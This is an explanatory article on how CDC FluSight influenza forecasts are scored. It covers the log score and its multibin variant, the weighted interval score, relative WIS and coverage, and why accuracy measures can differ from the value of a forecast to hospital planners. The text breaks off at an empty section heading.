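# Evaluating flu forecasts for public-health decisions: what accuracy metrics do and do not tell resource planners

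## Flu forecasts and the decisions they are meant to serve

Influenza forecasts estimate how much flu a place will see over the next few weeks or the rest of a winter, and how likely each possible amount is. Flu returns to the United States every year, but the size and timing of its epidemics vary a good deal, and two weeks' warning of a surge lets a hospital prepare in ways it otherwise couldn't. In 2013, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) invited outside researchers to compete at predicting the coming season. The competition became FluSight, a yearly challenge in which teams, many of them at universities, submit forecasts every week from autumn to late spring. The CDC combines these forecasts and publishes the result. After the season ends, it compares the forecasts with what happened.

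Evaluations of flu forecasts mostly measure accuracy, meaning how closely a forecast matched what health agencies later observed. Planners, the people who decide on vaccines, medicines, beds or staff, also want to know whether the forecast led to a better decision than a simpler guide would have. That improvement is the forecast's value. Accuracy and value often go together, but not always, and accuracy is much easier to measure.

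### What the forecasts predict

Most people with flu never take a test, so nobody has a weekly count of infections to forecast. Teams instead predict a surveillance signal, a number that health agencies collect routinely and that rises and falls with flu. Until 2020 the main signal was influenza-like illness (ILI), the percentage of outpatient visits for fever with cough or sore throat. Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, describe the network that collects ILI data, in which about 2,200 of more than 3,500 enrolled healthcare providers reported in a given week. Its records go back to the 1997–98 season, so modelers have many seasons of data to learn from. But ILI also includes illness caused by other viruses, and it doesn't measure hospital admissions.

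Since the 2021–22 season, the main signal has been hospital admissions, the weekly number of new patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. (The CDC issued no flu forecasts in 2020–21 because there was too little flu to produce stable ones, according to its *About Flu Forecasting*.) In October 2025 the agency added a second signal, the share of emergency department visits that result in a flu diagnosis. Admissions are much closer to what a hospital manager worries about, but the counts can be incomplete. At the start of December 2026, in 33 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, and the CDC warned that such gaps could affect the forecasts.

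Teams can forecast weekly figures for influenza-like illness (ILI) or hospital admissions, or a feature of the whole season. In the years of ILI forecasting, season onset was the first of at least three consecutive weeks at or above a threshold, which the CDC set at the average for non-flu weeks over the previous three seasons plus two standard deviations. Peak week is the week with the highest value, and peak height is that value. For admissions, teams may also give the probability that the rate will rise sharply, rise mildly, stay roughly stable, fall mildly or fall sharply.

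A forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, is shorter than its label suggests because data take time to arrive. Lutz and colleagues point out that in the ILI challenges, a "one week ahead" forecast estimated the week just gone, and "two weeks ahead" meant the current week. Only the three- and four-week forecasts covered future weeks, one and two weeks ahead respectively. The instructions in the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* number the weeks more plainly. Teams forecast the current week and the three after it. The agency's public page omits the last of these weeks. A planner who opened it on Wednesday, December 2, 2026 could see forecasts through the week of December 13 to 19, which gave 11 to 17 days' notice.

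### Reading a probabilistic forecast

Suppose that on a Wednesday in December, a team forecasts a state's flu admissions for the week after next. The state's hospitals admitted 380 flu patients last week. The numbers in this example are invented, but the format is FluSight's.

| Chance that admissions stay at or below the figure | 2.5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
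| Weekly admissions | 240 | 300 | 350 | 420 | 510 | 620 | 780 |

This forecast is probabilistic, meaning that it gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Each figure in the bottom row is a quantile. The 90% quantile is 620, so the team sees a 90% chance that admissions will be 620 or fewer. Two quantiles together make a prediction interval. The range from 300 to 620 leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, so it is an 80% interval, and 240 to 780 is a 95% interval. FluSight asks for 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, a paper by one of the competing teams.

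A hospital system that can absorb 620 flu admissions a week can see from the table that it has about a one in ten chance of exceeding that capacity. Someone who saw only the middle figure, 420, would not know about this risk.

You can't tell from a single week whether the "one in ten" is right, but over many weeks, 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The share that actually do is called their coverage. If coverage is only 60%, the intervals are too narrow and the team has been overconfident. The same check works for forecasts of the peak week, because teams give each week a probability (say 10% for the first week of January, 70% for the second and 20% for the third). Weeks given a 20% chance should turn out to be the peak about one time in five.

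Forecast intervals can be very wide. The CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), issued on December 2, put likely national admissions for the week ending December 19 between 14,200 and 53,300. This nearly fourfold range may accurately reflect what anyone could know in early December, but a planner would prepare very differently for the low end than for the high end.

### Baselines, ensembles and honest scores

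An average error of 100 admissions would be very good for California in January but very poor for Wyoming in October. Evaluators therefore compare each forecast with a baseline model simple enough for a planner to produce unaided. One kind of baseline carries the latest value forward, so in the invented state it would be centered on 380. Another uses the average of past seasons. Carrying the latest value forward works well while flu is changing slowly but badly on the steep part of an epidemic, and a historical average misses whatever is unusual about the current year. How impressive it is to beat a baseline depends on which baseline is used and which weeks are evaluated.

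An ensemble, at the other end, combines the forecasts of many models into one. The national forecast of December 2 drew on 53 forecasts from 43 modeling groups. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* describes several ways of combining FluSight submissions. One uses the median of the teams' 90% quantiles as the ensemble's 90% quantile, and does the same for the other 22 quantiles. A linear pool averages the teams' probabilities instead, and tends to give wider intervals when the teams disagree. An ensemble can also give more weight to teams with a good record. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared such "trained" ensembles with the untrained one that the CDC had used at the time, over three seasons of admissions.

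Combining forecasts seems to work. In Hines, Mathis and colleagues' *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), no single type of model was consistently ahead, but the CDC's ensemble ranked among the top performers every year. That makes it the sensible default for a planner who has no time to study 53 models. However, the CDC cautions that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, which is when a hospital would most want a warning.

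The organizers need a score to rank teams, and a poorly chosen score rewards forecasters for misreporting what they believe. Suppose a team believes there is a 70% chance that admissions will rise next week, and the organizers award points equal to the probability that the team placed on whatever happens. If the team reports 70%, it can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If it reports 100%, it can expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 points. The team can therefore expect a higher score if it exaggerates, and the planner then receives a forecast that is more certain than the team is.

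Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe, so they have no incentive to misreport. The log score, on which the CDC based its ILI rankings, and the weighted interval score (WIS), which it has used for admissions, are both proper in their standard forms. But two proper scores can rank the same teams differently because they penalize mistakes differently, and neither score's penalties necessarily reflect the deaths or expense that a mistake would cause at a given hospital.

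### The decisions and the notice they need

The CDC's current list of uses for flu forecasts includes allocating antiviral drugs, preparing for an influx of patients, assigning staff and beds, and communicating with clinicians and the public, including reminding people to get vaccinated before an expected rise in flu. Early hopes were more ambitious. According to the CDC's *Flu Activity Forecasting Website Launched*, if forecasters could predict the peak, officials could time vaccination clinics around it and, in a pandemic, school closures too.

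These lists don't include notice periods, so it is hard to tell which uses are realistic. The periods below are rough, typical values that will vary with contracts, stocks and local rules.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Approximate notice needed | Guide that reaches that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering vaccine | Clinics, pharmacies, health departments, ministries | Six months or more before the season | Past seasons; "what-if" scenarios |
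| Running a vaccination campaign | State and local health departments | Weeks to months, plus about two weeks for protection to build | Peak-week forecasts; weekly forecasts only for late reminders |
| Moving antivirals to where patients are | Health departments, pharmacies, hospitals | Days to a few weeks | Weekly forecasts |
| Opening beds or postponing planned operations | Hospital managers | Days to a few weeks | Weekly forecasts |
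| Changing staff rosters | Hospital and nursing managers | Two to six weeks; days for overtime or agency staff | Weekly forecasts, for the shorter changes |
| Issuing public messages and advice to clinicians | CDC, state and local health departments | Days | Weekly forecasts; estimates of current activity |

FluSight's weekly forecasts best fit the decisions in the lower rows of the table. They cannot guide vaccine orders, however accurate they become, and vaccination can also change the outcome being forecast. For long-range questions, the MADMC's *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026), which a University of Minnesota modeling center wrote for health officials, points to scenario models. These estimate what would happen over a whole season under stated assumptions, such as a 10%, 20% or 30% fall in vaccine uptake among older adults. The guide also distinguishes nowcasts,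 which estimate flu activity in the current week while reports are still arriving.

Weather forecasters faced the problem of short lead times long before flu forecasters did. Hail can ruin a crop, but Doswell and Brooks (1998) observe in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that storm warnings usually came less than an hour ahead, when a farmer could do almost nothing. The farmer's real decision was whether to buy hail insurance, which depended on the long-run frequency of hailstorms and hardly at all on the accuracy of the warnings. A clinic ordering vaccine in February is in much the same position.

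### Murphy's three kinds of good forecast

The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the standard account of what makes a forecast good in *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), which argued that forecasters and their users misunderstood each other because "good" had three meanings. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes, which proper scoring rules protect. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and it includes accuracy as health agencies score it. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers gain by using the forecast. In a line that Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote at the head of *Decisions, decisions…!*, Murphy wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value"; they acquire value by influencing what somebody does.

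JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain for people who check forecasts, uses a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of quality without value. The forecast will nearly always be right, but nobody will change their plans because of it.

The same thing can happen with flu admissions, and so can the reverse. Suppose, for simplicity, that hospitals in the invented state use a single-number forecast and open a surge ward whenever it exceeds 500 admissions for the week after next. When that week comes, 520 patients arrive.

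| Forecast | Predicted admissions | Error | Surge ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's value carried forward | 380 | 140 | Stays closed |
| Team A | 490 | 30 | Stays closed |
| Team B | 620 | 100 | Opens |

Team A's forecast has less than a quarter of the baseline's error, but it does not change the decision because both forecasts, 380 and 490, fall below the threshold for opening the ward. Team B's error is more than three times Team A's, yet its forecast is the only one of the three that would lead planners to open the ward.

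If Team B's forecasts always run 100 too high, the hospitals will also open and staff the ward unnecessarily in every week when between 400 and 500 patients come. Whether planners should prefer Team B therefore depends on how the cost of an idle ward compares with the harm of a bed shortage. JWGFVR makes the same point about fog at airports, where a missed event can be so expensive that deliberate overforecasting is justified despite the false alarms. The hospitals' own rule is also part of the problem, because it doesn't use the full set of quantiles. In the earlier forecast, those quantiles gave a median of only 420 but a little over a one in four chance that admissions would pass 500. A hospital especially worried about a shortage might open the ward on that basis, without needing an exaggerated forecast.

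Murphy, summarizing the research of the time, called the relation between forecast quality and value inherently nonlinear, and warned that value might even fall as measured quality rose if evaluators ignored that quality has several dimensions. Doswell and Brooks show how this can happen. Suppose an agency judges its forecasters by the share of real events that they predicted. They can raise that share simply by predicting the event more often, which leaves a user for whom false alarms are expensive worse off. Doswell and Brooks conclude that no single measure of accuracy can suit every user. Yet they also think it unlikely that most users would gain from forecasts that became less accurate by any reasonable measure, which seems right, since planners can't count on luck like Team B's.

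Disease forecasters were slow to take up this argument. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature, including studies that public health agencies helped produce, and found no explicit connection between how researchers scored forecasts and how anyone used them. They describe a general way to connect the two. An analyst first specifies the loss from each possible action under each possible outcome, then finds the action that would minimize expected loss if the forecast were right, and scores the forecast by the loss that action would actually have caused. Any score built this way is proper, so forecasters still can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. The first step is the hard one, because someone has to decide how much loss to assign to an empty ward and to turning a patient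 away.

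## The CDC's outpatient-illness forecasts and the log score, 2013 to 2020

Before the CDC's forecasting challenge, the best-known attempt to track flu by computer was Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 estimated current influenza-like illness (ILI) from Google searches. In 2009 its developers reported an average correlation of 0.97 between their estimates and CDC figures they had not used to fit the model. But correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together. If the true weekly figures are 2%, 3% and 5%, estimates of 4%, 6% and 10% have a perfect correlation of 1. The estimates for the 2012–13 season were wrong in roughly this way. At the peak they were about twice the CDC's figure, so a clinic that hired staff to match them would have hired far too many.

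### A contest with judges

The CDC still had high hopes for data of this kind when it announced its first challenge, the *Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge*, the following November. Contestants had to use some form of digital data, such as tweets or web searches, to forecast the start, peak week, peak height and duration of the season every two weeks from December to late March (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016). Nine teams completed the challenge, submitting 13 sets of forecasts, and five of the teams used Google Flu Trends. Three judges awarded up to 65 points for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, 25 for methodology and 10 for geographic scope, plus up to 50 bonus points for regional forecasts. A team from Columbia University won the $75,000 prize.

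A forecast counted as accurate if it was within one week, or one percentage point, of the observed value. Few early forecasts met this standard. On December 2, the median forecast put the peak in the week of January 26. The peak came five weeks earlier, in the week of December 22, and only one of the 13 forecasts was within a week of it. On January 2, when the peak had passed but the CDC had not yet published the data for it, only two were. By January 30, 11 forecasts were within a week, but the CDC's chart already showed the peak by then.

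Teams in the contest also reported their confidence in different ways. Some gave no indication of it, some wrote "high" or "low", and others gave an interval or a probability. Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Results from the second year of a collaborative effort to forecast influenza* that this made the forecasts less useful, so for 2014–15 the CDC and the teams agreed on a common format. Each team would divide 100% of probability among bins. The bins were single weeks for the timing of onset and peak, and single percentage points for ILI levels (3% to just under 4%, for example). An official could then weigh the probability of an outcome against the cost of preparing for it. The organizers also dropped season duration, which by itself did not help answer any public-health question, and added weekly ILI one to four weeks ahead.

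### The log score and "skill"

Once teams submitted probabilities, the CDC could score forecasts with a formula instead of judges. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the bin where the outcome fell. A probability of 1 scores 0, 0.6 scores −0.51, and 0.1 scores −2.30. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the CDC gave −10 to any forecast that had assigned the outcome zero probability. It also gave −10 for any forecast that a team failed to submit.

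Few health officials think in logarithms, so the CDC averaged the log scores over many weeks and converted the average back to a number between 0 and 1, which it called forecast skill:

skill = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the n forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. The result is their geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one of them is very low. Two forecasts that gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a skill of 0.3. Nine forecasts at 0.6 and one at zero have a skill of 0.23. Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues chose this method because a forecast that gives almost no probability to what then happens is especially dangerous to act on.

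A skill of 0.3 therefore means that the team typically gave about a 30% chance to what actually happened, with heavy penalties for the weeks when it gave much less. It does not mean that the team was right 30% of the time, although *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting of influenza-like illness* interprets skill this way, taking a log score of −0.5 to imply a correct forecast about 61% of the time. A team that gives the true peak week 30% every year, and every other week less than that, has a skill of 0.3 even though the week it considers most likely is always the true peak.

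A planner can't tell whether a skill of 0.3 is good without knowing the place and the target. In *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States*, Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019) calculated the skill of forecasting weekly ILI using only the average of other seasons. It was 0.37 in New England, where a team with a skill of 0.3 would have done worse than the historical average, and 0.12 in the region around Texas, where 0.3 would have been a large improvement. Lutz and colleagues say that for this reason the CDC set no threshold for a useful skill and instead compared teams with each other and with a historical average.

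So skill can help a planner choose between two forecasts of the same thing in the same place. It can't show whether a team's misses were too high or too low, because the log score doesn't depend on where the rest of the probability went. Two teams might each give 30% to the true value, but one puts the other 70% just below it and the other puts it far above. Their scores would be identical, but a hospital would end up with very different numbers of beds depending on which forecast it followed. Last season's skill also isn't the chance that this week's forecast is right. To judge that chance, the planner needs the probabilities in the forecast itself and some evidence that the team's past probabilities were reliable.

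### Credit for near misses

In 2015–16 the CDC narrowed the ILI bins to half a percentage point and began to count the probability in the bins on either side of the outcome too. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, give the reason. Clinics report late and the CDC revises its ILI figures for weeks, so a small revision could push the outcome into the next bin and ruin the score of a good forecast. The organizers later cut the bins to a tenth of a point and counted five on each side. For onset and peak week they counted one week on each side. This "multibin" log score is the logarithm of all the probability inside the window:

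multibin score = ln(p from d bins below the outcome to d bins above it)

Reich and colleagues defend the window by arguing that public health officials designed it to reflect "accuracy of practical significance". On this view, a planner will do much the same thing whether the peak comes in the second or third week of January.

That seems reasonable for timing, but the ILI window was the same width in every region, even though the size of flu epidemics varied. In 2015–16, in the region that includes Colorado and Utah, ILI rose from a threshold of 1.4% to a peak of 2.2%. The three bins that counted as correct covered 1.5 percentage points. A team could have put all its probability on the bin from 1.5% to 2.0% every week and earned a perfect skill score for the whole epidemic without distinguishing its start from its peak. This may partly explain why short-term forecasts for that region had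 some of the highest scores in the country.

The statistician Johannes Bracher raised a different objection in a 2019 letter, which he expanded in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*. Unlike the ordinary log score, the multibin version is improper, meaning that it can reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak will fall in week 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the score counts all the probability placed within one week of the actual peak. The forecaster would get a better expected score by reporting that the peak is certain to fall in week 2 than by reporting those probabilities.

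| Peak falls in | Forecaster's belief | Score for reporting that belief | Score for putting everything on week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.4 | ln(0.4 + 0.2) = −0.51 | 0 |
| Week 2 | 0.2 | ln(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0 | 0 |
| Week 3 | 0.4 | ln(0.2 + 0.4) = −0.51 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.8 × ln 0.6 = −0.41 | 0 |

The forecaster gets a perfect score by claiming certainty about the week they think least likely. Under the ordinary log score, with its floor of −10, that claim would average −8, while the honest forecast would average −1.05.

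Bracher explains that counting the neighboring bins has the same effect as blurring a forecast, by sharing each bin's probability equally with its neighbors, and then applying the ordinary log score. Because the scoring blurs the forecast, forecasters gain by submitting something sharper than they believe. To see how much this mattered, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17, treated them as the team's real beliefs, and sharpened them to suit the score. The altered forecasts did better on all seven targets. For ILI one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to a rise in skill from 0.74 to 0.83. On the other six targets, skill rose by between 0.02 and 0.04. Some of the altered forecasts no longer made sense as guidance for health officials, because they were rows of spikes with gaps between them that gave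 no probability to some values in the middle of the likely range.

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But modelers routinely tune their models to the measure the organizers will use, and that could unintentionally produce overconfident forecasts.

Reich and seven colleagues, two of them at the CDC, replied in September 2019 in a letter titled *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. Lutz and colleagues describe the window as a compromise between strictly proper scoring and the need for "coarser categorizations for communication and decision-making purposes". Reich and colleagues had already conceded in their larger study that the score was improper, but noted a suggestion that the difference might be negligible with enough forecasts. Based on Bracher's figures, the difference appears to have been usually small, though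 large enough to change the order of closely matched teams.

The defenders were right that planners think in coarse categories, but that didn't require an improper score. The wide bins of 2014–15 were also coarse, but they were fixed, so the log score had no moving window to exploit. Their drawback, which the window was meant to fix, was that a forecast could fail because the outcome fell just across the edge of a bin. Bracher proposed ranking teams by the ordinary log score and publishing something easier to read beside it.

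Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the CDC used the multibin score through the 2018–19 season and returned to a single bin for 2019–20. They also point out that the floor of −10 makes even the ordinary log score improper. This matters much less than the multibin score's flaw, since the floor affects only outcomes that a forecast gives less than about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

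### Four seasons of results

Lutz and colleagues list the best skill any team achieved on each target. The labels for the weekly ILI targets count weeks from the last published data, so the table also gives the week each forecast described.

| Target | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILI "1 week ahead" (last week) | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| ILI "2 weeks ahead" (this week) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
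| ILI "3 weeks ahead" (next week) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| ILI "4 weeks ahead" (the week after next) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Season onset | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Peak week | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Peak height | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The apparent leap in 2015–16 owes a lot to the new window. When McGowan and colleagues scored that season by the old rules, the best one-week skill fell from 0.89 to 0.63. That still beats the 0.43 of the year before, so short-term forecasts probably did improve. For the peak week, the old rules give a best skill of only 0.06, against 0.49 a year earlier. The season peaked in March, much later than usual, and models that had learned from past winters were looking for the peak too soon. (Peak height is harder to compare. McGowan and colleagues give the best 2014–15 skill as 0.35, twice the figure in the original report.)

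These are also the best models on each target, and a planner could have identified them only afterward. The typical entry was much weaker. In 2014–15, the average across the seven models scored below the historical average on five of the seven national targets. In 2015–16, the median team had a skill of 0.66 for last week's ILI, against 0.41 for the historical average, but only 0.29 for the week after next, against 0.40. Only three of the 14 models beat the historical average for the week after next, and only one did for season onset.

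A planner who used a plain average of all the teams' forecasts would have done well. In 2015–16, this ensemble beat the historical average on all seven national targets, scoring 0.47 against 0.40 for the week after next and 0.51 against 0.27 for peak height, but only 0.12 against 0.11 for season onset. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza*, combined 21 models, with weights based on their accuracy in earlier seasons. In 2017–18, one of the largest flu seasons in 15 years, their ensemble on average beat each of its component models and the CDC's simple average, and it came second in the challenge.

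### Seven seasons and 22 models

One winter is a small sample, since flu tends to be early or late, mild or severe, in much of the country at once. Reich and colleagues therefore had five research groups run 22 models on every week from 2010–11 through 2016–17. Most of those seasons were over when the groups began collaborating in early 2017, so the teams recreated the forecasts using only earlier data, as far as the archives allowed. The teams were discouraged from tuning their models to the results, but they still knew how those winters had turned out, which might have slightly inflated their scores.

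| Target | Historical baseline | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| ILI last week | about 0.27 | 0.55 |
| ILI this week | about 0.27 | 0.44 |
| ILI next week | about 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ILI the week after next | about 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Season onset | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Peak week | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Peak height | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The scores use the multibin window. The leading model in the first four rows has the best average over all four horizons. The baseline's score of 0.27 is its average across ten regions and the nation. The baseline makes the same forecast for a given week at every horizon, so its score should barely change from row to row. A forecast that gave every possible ILI value equal probability scored 0.08.

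Fifteen of the 22 models beat the baseline in at least six of the seven seasons when they estimated last week's ILI, but only seven did when they forecast the week after next. The type of model made little difference. The three best models built on the mechanics of disease transmission and the three best purely statistical ones scored within 0.06 of each other on every target.

The quality of the data mattered more. In the region that includes California, the CDC eventually revised over half of its first ILI figures by more than half a percentage point, compared with fewer than 1% in the region around Chicago. When a first figure was about three percentage points too low, the skill of forecasts based on it fell by 0.29, more than the leading model's advantage over the baseline. Revisions could also change the estimated start of the season. In the region around New York in 2015–16, the data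 first put the onset in the second week of January. A revision in March moved it back to December, and another in late May moved it to the end of January. Health officials there could not have had a settled answer about whether the season had started until it was over.

### Accuracy where planners needed it

The most accurate FluSight forecasts estimated illness in the week that had just ended. Officials could use them before clinics reported, but they gave hospitals no advance notice. Only the forecast for the week after next looked about two weeks ahead, the minimum notice hospitals typically need to change staff rosters. At that horizon, the leading model scored 0.31, compared with roughly 0.27 for a forecast based on past seasons. These averages also hide changes in accuracy over the season. McGowan and colleagues found that short-term skill was highest in the quiet weeks before and after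 the epidemic and lowest around the peak, when they thought forecasts were likely to be most valuable.

Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues meant onset and peak forecasts to inform the timing of vaccination and treatment campaigns, and forecasts of peak height to help hospitals manage a surge. The leading models' scores on these seasonal targets look more promising, at two to three times the baseline, but they include peak forecasts made after the peak had passed. In 2014–15 the national peak week ended on December 27 and the CDC's scoring ran until April 13, so 16 of the 26 weekly forecasts were for a peak that had already happened. Reich and colleagues lined up seven seasons by the date of the peak and found that a week beforehand, only three of the 22 models gave a probability of 0.3 or more to the right week, give or take one. In the peak week, 14 did. Only one model gave an average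 probability above 0.3 to the right height, give or take half a percentage point, before the peak.

McGowan and colleagues argue that recognizing the peak is useful even after it has passed. Published data run one to two weeks behind and are later revised, so officials can't easily tell whether a dip is the end of the surge or a gap in reporting. A forecast that gives a high probability that the peak is over could help a hospital decide when to release agency staff and rebook postponed operations. This is probably the best case for the seasonal forecasts, though it applies to winding down a response rather than preparing one.

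To decide how much capacity to prepare, a hospital needs to know in advance how high the peak will be, especially in a bad year. The best team's skill for peak height was 0.66 in the mild 2015–16 season but only 0.26 in the severe 2017–18 season. In 2014–15, another intense season, only one of seven models beat the historical average on this target. The log score can show that forecasters gave too little probability to such peaks, but not what their errors would have cost a hospital. A later re-scoring of FluSight forecasts by cost and loss addressed that question.

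## The CDC's hospital-admission forecasts and the weighted interval score, since 2021

COVID-19 made influenza-like illness (ILI) a much poorer guide to flu. People changed how they sought care, and many of those who came to a clinic with a fever and a cough had COVID-19 instead. The CDC therefore switched FluSight from ILI to hospital admissions when it resumed the forecasting challenge in 2021 (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). The admissions data came from a system the federal government had set up during the pandemic to count COVID-19 patients in hospitals. From February 2, 2022, the government required most hospitals to report flu admissions as well. No earlier system had collected laboratory-confirmed flu admissions in the same way from all 50 states.

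Teams that had learned from more than 20 years of ILI data now had to forecast hospital admissions, a series with almost no history, and its first two seasons were unusual. In 2021–22, flu came in two waves, the second of which lasted into June. The next season started so early that admissions peaked at the beginning of December, at 26,600 a week.

### How the weighted interval score works

The log score had relied on fixed bins, and it's hard to choose bins for admissions that suit both Wyoming and California. FluSight teams now submit quantiles instead, and the CDC scores them with the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher and colleagues build it up from a score for a single prediction interval. If the interval runs from l to u and the outcome is y, then

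interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (shortfall of y below l) + (2/α) × (excess of y above u)

Here α is the probability that the forecast places outside the interval, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The first term is the interval's width. The second applies only if the outcome falls below the interval (overprediction), and the third only if it falls above (underprediction). The multiplier 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval and 40 for a 95% interval, so the score penalizes a miss more heavily when the team was more confident that the interval would contain the outcome.

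The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median, m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½)

FluSight's 23 quantiles form 11 intervals and a median. The hypothetical December forecast for a state has seven quantiles, which form three intervals around a median of 420. Suppose again that 520 patients arrive.

| Part of the forecast | Width | Penalty for missing | Weight | Contribution |
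|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 420 | none | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50% interval, 350 to 510 | 160 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 80% interval, 300 to 620 | 320 | 0 | 0.1 | 32 |
| 95% interval, 240 to 780 | 540 | 0 | 0.025 | 13.5 |

The contributions add up to 145.5, and dividing by 3.5 gives a WIS of 41.6 admissions. A single-number forecast of 420 would have scored 100, the same as its error. The intervals improved the score because they showed that 520 was quite possible.

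Interval widths account for 24.4 of the 41.6 and underprediction for 17.1 (figures are rounded). Overprediction adds nothing because the forecast was too low. A planner choosing between two models with the same WIS should look at this breakdown. One model may score poorly because its intervals are wide and the other because it repeatedly forecasts too few patients, and the second problem can leave people waiting for beds.

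Unlike the log score, the WIS also depends on how far a forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a day on which a hospital needed 190 beds. The first had an average of 60 beds and a 95% quantile of 118, and the second had an average of 80 and a 95% quantile of 128. The first does slightly better on the log score because its wider spread gave a little more probability to 190. The second has the lower, and therefore better, WIS (87.8 versus 103.9) because most of its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have been 72 beds short with the first forecast and 62 short with the second. Bracher and colleagues add that the harsher log score may still be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

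The WIS has two limits for bed planning. It penalizes an interval equally for being 50 admissions too low or 50 too high. This amounts to averaging over many planners who weigh shortages against unused beds differently, but a given hospital weighs them in only one way. The WIS also scores each week separately. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of exceeding a hospital's capacity in each of the next four weeks. The chance of exceeding it at least once could be anywhere from 10%, if all four weeks would exceed it together, to 40%, if at most one week could. The weekly quantiles don't determine this chance, and the WIS doesn't test it.

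### Relative WIS and coverage

The CDC calculates a model's relative WIS by dividing its WIS by that of a baseline, which carries last week's count forward. A relative WIS below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline. If the baseline had a WIS of 70 in the invented state, the team's relative WIS would be 41.6 / 70, or 0.59.

The relative WIS can make a gain sound larger than it is. Mathis and colleagues found that the CDC's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.82 in 2021–22. Its average WIS was 13.9 admissions per state and week, against 17.0 for the baseline, an improvement of about three admissions. In the busier 2022–23 season, a relative WIS of 0.77 corresponded to an improvement of 16 admissions.

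A baseline that expects no change is also easy to beat while flu is rising, since any planner can see the rise and extend the line. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, included simple models in its review of the 2024–25 season. One continued the trend of the last four weeks, and another used the same weeks of past seasons. Both did clearly worse than most of the serious entries, as did the CDC's baseline. The trend line was usually about right after flu had taken off, but its occasional errors were very large. The better forecasts therefore do seem to improve on what a planner could work out by extending the recent trend.

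Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals, shows whether those intervals are reliable, which relative WIS can't show. A team can raise its coverage just by widening its intervals. In 2021–22, one ensemble's 95% intervals contained 97% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 71%, so the 50% intervals were much wider than they needed to be.

A model can have a very good WIS even when its prediction intervals are too narrow. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, describe their FluSight entry, Influpaint. It treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and fills in the missing weeks as photo software fills in a missing patch. In 2024–25 it had the lowest average WIS of 36 models, yet its 90% intervals contained the outcome only 52.6% of the time,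 and its 50% intervals only 14.8%. Its forecasts were evidently close enough to the outcomes to give it a good average score despite the narrow intervals. A hospital that chose the model for its rank and prepared for its 90% range would have found the outcome outside that range nearly half the time.

Influpaint ranked only 11th on relative WIS that season. An average WIS depends on which weeks and states a team submitted forecasts for, and a few large states can dominate it. Relative WIS compares a model with the baseline on the same weeks and states, so it is fairer when teams skip some.

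### What changes on a log scale

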